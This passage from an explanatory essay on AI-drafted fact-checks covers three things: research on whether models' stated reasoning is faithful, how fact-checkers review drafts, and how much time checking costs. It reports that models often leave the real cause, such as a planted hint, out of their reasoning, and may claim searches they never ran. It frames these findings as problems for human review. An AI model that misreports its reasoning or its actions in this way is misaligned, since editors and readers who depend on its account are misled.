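One reply is that people can't see inside their colleagues' heads either, and trust them because they have usually been right. A model could earn trust the same way, but it would need a long record. Lijo (2026) gives the arithmetic in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves. If *k* drafts in a row pass a full check, a team can be 95% confident that the share of faulty drafts is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean drafts in a row. At one draft per working day, this would take more than a year, and the developer might well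 replace the model before then.

Readers don't have to trust the author of a sentence if they can check it against its source, but they can't check for omissions this way. An editor who didn't do the research can't tell from the text whether a model left out a survey because the survey was irrelevant or because the model never processed that page.

### Does a model's stated reasoning match what it did?

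An American investigative journalist told Warren and colleagues that if a tool described its own methods, she would worry about whether it was "hallucinating the methodology". A draft might say "we searched police records back to 2013" when nobody had. That would be a serious error for an organisation that promises readers a check they can repeat, even if the verdict was right.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how a system reached its output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg, and describes two ways a model's explanation can be unfaithful. It can state reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did.

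To test for omissions, researchers put a hint in a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, its stated reasoning omits the cause. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently do this. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the reasoning.

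Newer results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the study used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but also a 2026 finding that models often keep writing out reasoning steps long after they have settled on an answer. In reviewing earlier work, *Legibility* reports that larger models may be less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that they are generally more faithful.

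In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness on fact-checking itself. They gave three open models claims with two pieces of evidence each, and asked them to choose a verdict and explain how certain they were. They then inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changed the uncertainty a lot. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned influential words 3 to 13 percentage points less often than words that hardly mattered. These were small models, with 9 to 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how the leading ones would do.

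Three of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if the explanations didn't reflect how the tool worked. One of them, from Poland, wanted a tool to point out the clues in a manipulated video and accepted that "maybe it's not working like that, inside this black box".

Her position makes sense when readers can check the clues themselves. If a video shows a mouth moving out of time with the words, it doesn't matter whether the software detected the same thing. Human fact-checkers also tidy up their accounts of how they reached a verdict, and some told the same researchers that they partly rely on instinct. Faithfulness matters more when the editor uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the tool without a full check, because a clear but unfaithful explanation would give false reassurance.

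Faithfulness also has an unusual meaning when a fact-checker supplies the verdict, as Sahnan and colleagues assumed in their writing task. The article should reflect the fact-checker's reasons, since the model didn't reach the verdict. The model has to guess those reasons unless someone includes them in the prompt. Two or three sentences on why the team chose "misleading" would probably help more than asking the model to reveal its thinking.

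### What fact-checkers want a tool to show

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted tools explained in terms of a fact-checker's work, not a computer scientist's. When one tool's makers linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, one American journalist appreciated the openness but had "no idea what that means". She would rather know that the tool had searched a person's posts from the last 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords.

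This table applies the interviewees' main requests to the burglary claim. The last column shows whether ordinary software can record the information or the model has to write it.

| Request | What the tool might show | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches made | The police database, with the search terms, dates and filters | Software |
| Sources checked | Every document opened, and why the tool rejected some | Software for the list, the model for the reasons |
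| Passage behind each step | The rows for 2013 to 2023, next to the sentence about the earlier decline | The model chooses, and a person can check |
| Reasons for uncertainty | "Police changed how they count burglaries in 2019, so older figures may not be comparable" | The model |
| Missing information | "No document evaluates the new patrols. Ask the police whether one exists" | The model |

A log of searches is accurate whether or not the model's reasoning is faithful. A newsroom could largely prevent the model from claiming searches it never ran by having the program insert the log and forbidding the model to describe searches in its own words. Invented reasons are harder to prevent, because no log shows why a model gave more weight to one document than another.

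Interviewees found confidence scores especially unhelpful. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" The fact-checker who raised the problem of warrants said a score alone would make him more sceptical. He would welcome a reason, such as that the data came from a scientist who had had many papers retracted.

A confidence percentage also doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. A score of 70% might result from two good sources that conflict, a single weak source, or a vague claim. A fact-checker would compare the sources' methods in the first case, look for a better source in the second, and ask the speaker what she meant in the third.

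Seven of the ten interviewees also wanted to know where a system came from, particularly what data it was trained on. A Nigerian journalist, whose accent most AI tools couldn't recognize, hoped developers would use more African data. A team can use such information to decide not to rely on a tool for certain languages or countries, although it doesn't help them find a faulty sentence.

### Can a system explain its doubts?

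Sun and colleagues built a system called CLUE to give reasons for uncertainty in words. It first measures the uncertainty from the probabilities *p* that the model assigns to three verdicts (supported, refuted and neutral):

uncertainty = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃)

Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an uncertainty of 0.39, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. CLUE then uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it connects words, to find pairs of passages that influenced the answer. Another model labels each pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs in the prompt and asks for an explanation of how they affected the model's certainty.

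CLUE made the explanations more faithful. In the best case, they mentioned influential words about 10 percentage points more often than uninfluential ones, whereas without CLUE they mentioned them less often. The relationship is still weak. CLUE needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a newsroom couldn't simply add it to a commercial chatbot.

The evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations is weaker than it looks. Twelve lay raters ranked three explanations for each claim, one from an ordinary prompt and two from versions of CLUE. CLUE reportedly came first for overall quality in 68% of cases, about twice as often as the ordinary prompt. But this figure appears to combine the two versions, and random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time. For helpfulness, the share was 73%, slightly above chance.

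*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether such explanations help people make decisions. The 208 crowd workers saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, its certainty score and two evidence documents they could open. One group also received CLUE-style explanations of the uncertainty, another ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third neither. Participants had up to five minutes to accept the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

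Half the verdicts were wrong by design. Participants accepted 32% of the wrong verdicts when they saw uncertainty explanations, 39% when they saw verdict explanations and 36% when they saw neither. These differences could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that explaining uncertainty made people less likely to accept wrong verdicts.

The explanations could also be confusing. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI correctly called this false, with 31% certainty. Its uncertainty explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" that energy. It first counted the headline as evidence against the claim, then counted a few words from the same headline as agreeing with it. Seeing this poor reasoning might help a fact-checker, because it shows that the model misread the source. A smoother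 explanation could have hidden the misreading. One participant said that reading the explanations sometimes helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

### How long a draft takes to check

The experts who graded QRAFT's articles for Sahnan and colleagues said that AI-generated articles need more scrutiny than other fact-checks they read. They felt that a complete draft saved little time but gave them ideas for structuring their own article. They were giving impressions rather than measured times, but an invented example shows how they could be right.

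Suppose a fact-checker has finished researching the burglary claim and would need four hours (240 minutes) to write the article. A model produces a draft with 40 factual sentences. She spends three minutes on each, opening the link, finding the passage and comparing it with the sentence. Six of the sentences (15%) are faulty, which is close to the share of citations that gave no support at all in the biomedical test of research agents described earlier.

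| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Prepare the documents and instructions | 15 |
| Check 40 sentences at 3 minutes each | 120 |
| Correct 6 faulty sentences at 10 minutes each | 60 |
| Turn summary into argument | 60 |
| **Total with the draft** | **255** |
| **Writing from scratch** | **240** |

The draft adds 15 minutes to her work. It would save time only if it had four or fewer faulty sentences. If a better model halved the number of faulty sentences to three, she would save 15 minutes. If the tool instead displayed the relevant passage beside each sentence, and this halved the checking time, she would save 45 minutes even with six faulty sentences. In this example, making the draft easier to check saves more time than making it more accurate.

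Even a flawless draft would take 135 minutes to prepare and check, because she can't know in advance that it is flawless. She could therefore work at most 1.8 times as fast. Lijo finds the same kind of limit in GDPval, an OpenAI test based on professional tasks. When OpenAI announced the test, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.12 to 1.39. Review time alone would limit the speedup to a factor of 3.6, however good the model's work was. Newer models should fail less often, but people could exceed this limit only by reviewing faster or if they could safely skip the review.

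Writing is also only part of a fact-check. If the research took 12 hours, saving 45 minutes on the article would shorten the total time by less than 5%.

The fact-checker could save much more time by checking less. Suppose she checks only the ten sentences that look suspicious and finds two of the six errors. Including the other work, this takes her 125 minutes and saves 115, but leaves four errors in the published article. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors published. If her own article would have had no errors, the result is about 29 minutes per error. The shortcut is worthwhile only if dealing with a published error takes less time than that. Investigating a complaint, rewriting the passage and publishing a correction would probably take longer, even without counting the damage to the organisation's reputation.

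### Steering the draft instead of repairing it

The experts were more hopeful about a system that let them step in earlier. They told Sahnan and colleagues they would like to set their preferences and guide the model at each intermediate stage, which could produce a draft that is easy to edit.

QRAFT's design suggests that a fact-checker could save work by correcting the notes and outline before the model writes a 2,000-word article. If the planning agent's notes omit the table showing that burglaries were already falling, she could add it in a minute, whereas she may have to rewrite the argument if she finds the omission only in the finished article. She could also add missing reasoning to the outline. However, the researchers didn't test a version with a person in control, so the time saved is unknown.

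A fact-checker could also write the article herself and ask a model to criticise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* cites a 2025 laboratory study by Mohammadi and Yasseri suggesting that AI feedback that argues with the writer could be the most effective kind for improving human-written notes. This avoids most of the checking, because she already knows where her facts came from and can ignore bad suggestions.

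### Whether people catch fluent errors

All these calculations assume that reviewers notice the errors in the sentences they check, and that they keep checking when the text looks good. In the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though they could open the evidence with one click. Those who rejected a wrong verdict hadn't necessarily found the mistake, since they could ask for more research.

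Written explanations also reduced how much evidence people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. An explanation can be a useful summary, but if it misrepresents the source, a reader who stops there won't find out.

The layout seems to matter a great deal. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, but when the evidence was in the same window, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants had also been told to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some judged it more credible simply because it contained statistics, whereas a professional would ask who had produced them.

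People also differ in which aids they find useful. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 participants used four tools to check claims in an article. They used the automatic check on 58% of the claims they investigated, but named it the most helpful for only 23% of their verdicts, less often than two of the other tools.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. About 11% checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers point out that this could miss the errors that are hardest to notice. For example, a link to the right police report but the wrong year is unlikely to look suspicious.

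Some respondents had stopped checking because the answers had usually been right. Others said they used AI to be quick, and checking defeated that purpose. These are members of the public describing their own behaviour, and fact-checkers are trained to be more careful, but skilled professionals can also make mistakes when they use AI. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants received a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those with AI finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

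A more accurate AI system may not solve this problem, because people check its output less. In Lijo's mathematical model, each extra minute of checking is less likely than the last to find an error, so a sensible worker stops when another minute isn't worth it. With a better system, the worker stops sooner and saves time, but about as many errors get through as before, until the system is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile at all.

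If the worker overestimates the system's accuracy, more errors get through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs of nine figures each. When told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. The experiment did not test people, but it shows how an exaggerated reputation for accuracy can produce worse work.

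### How a wrong fact-check affects readers

An error that reaches readers can change what they believe. In a study by He, Horne and Nevo (2026), *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated their trust again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search and drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news sites. The chatbots judged between 80% and 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

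| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. People were harder to persuade that a false headline was true, but their trust still rose. These shifts occurred even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. In the first study, calling a true headline "unverifiable" lowered trust by 0.63 points, so a cautious verdict can also do harm when the model has missed available evidence.

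The experiment measured trust immediately after the conversation, so the effect may fade. It also tested chatbots, not articles from a fact-checking organisation. Readers who rely on such an organisation might be more easily misled by its mistakes, because they expect a professional to have checked the text.

### Rules on drafting, disclosure and sign-off

Fact-checking organisations generally have a person check a model's output before it reaches the public, as the guidelines Fengler described show. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the IFCN's code also requires signatories to correct their mistakes openly. The code covers machine-written drafts like any others, so a signatory can't excuse a false sentence by blaming the software.

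The code is less clear about whether a team must disclose that a model drafted an article. If the model selected the evidence, it was arguably part of the method, and readers should know. Readers would learn little about the check from a disclosure that the model only corrected the grammar. The fact-checkers Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed wanted transparency about any use of AI to write or combine Community Notes.

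A useful disclosure would describe what people did with the draft. "A language model drafted this article from the eight documents listed below, and an editor compared every sentence with its source" is more informative than "We used AI". In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check the results, and some asked how to do this. They were judging notices for AI products, but their preferences may also apply to articles.

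The value of human sign-off also depends on how carefully the editor checks the draft, which can range from opening every link to skimming the first page. The amount of checking could reasonably depend on the stakes. Bozkurt and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for social media, in which AI and volunteers handle simpler claims and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. For a published fact-check, an organisation could require the editor to record which sources she opened.

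To find out whether sign-off works, a team needs to count the errors that get past it. Lijo recommends an independent audit of finished work by someone who doesn't know whether AI helped produce it. A fact-checking team could audit a sample of articles written with and without machine drafts, and compare the errors and hours spent for the two groups.
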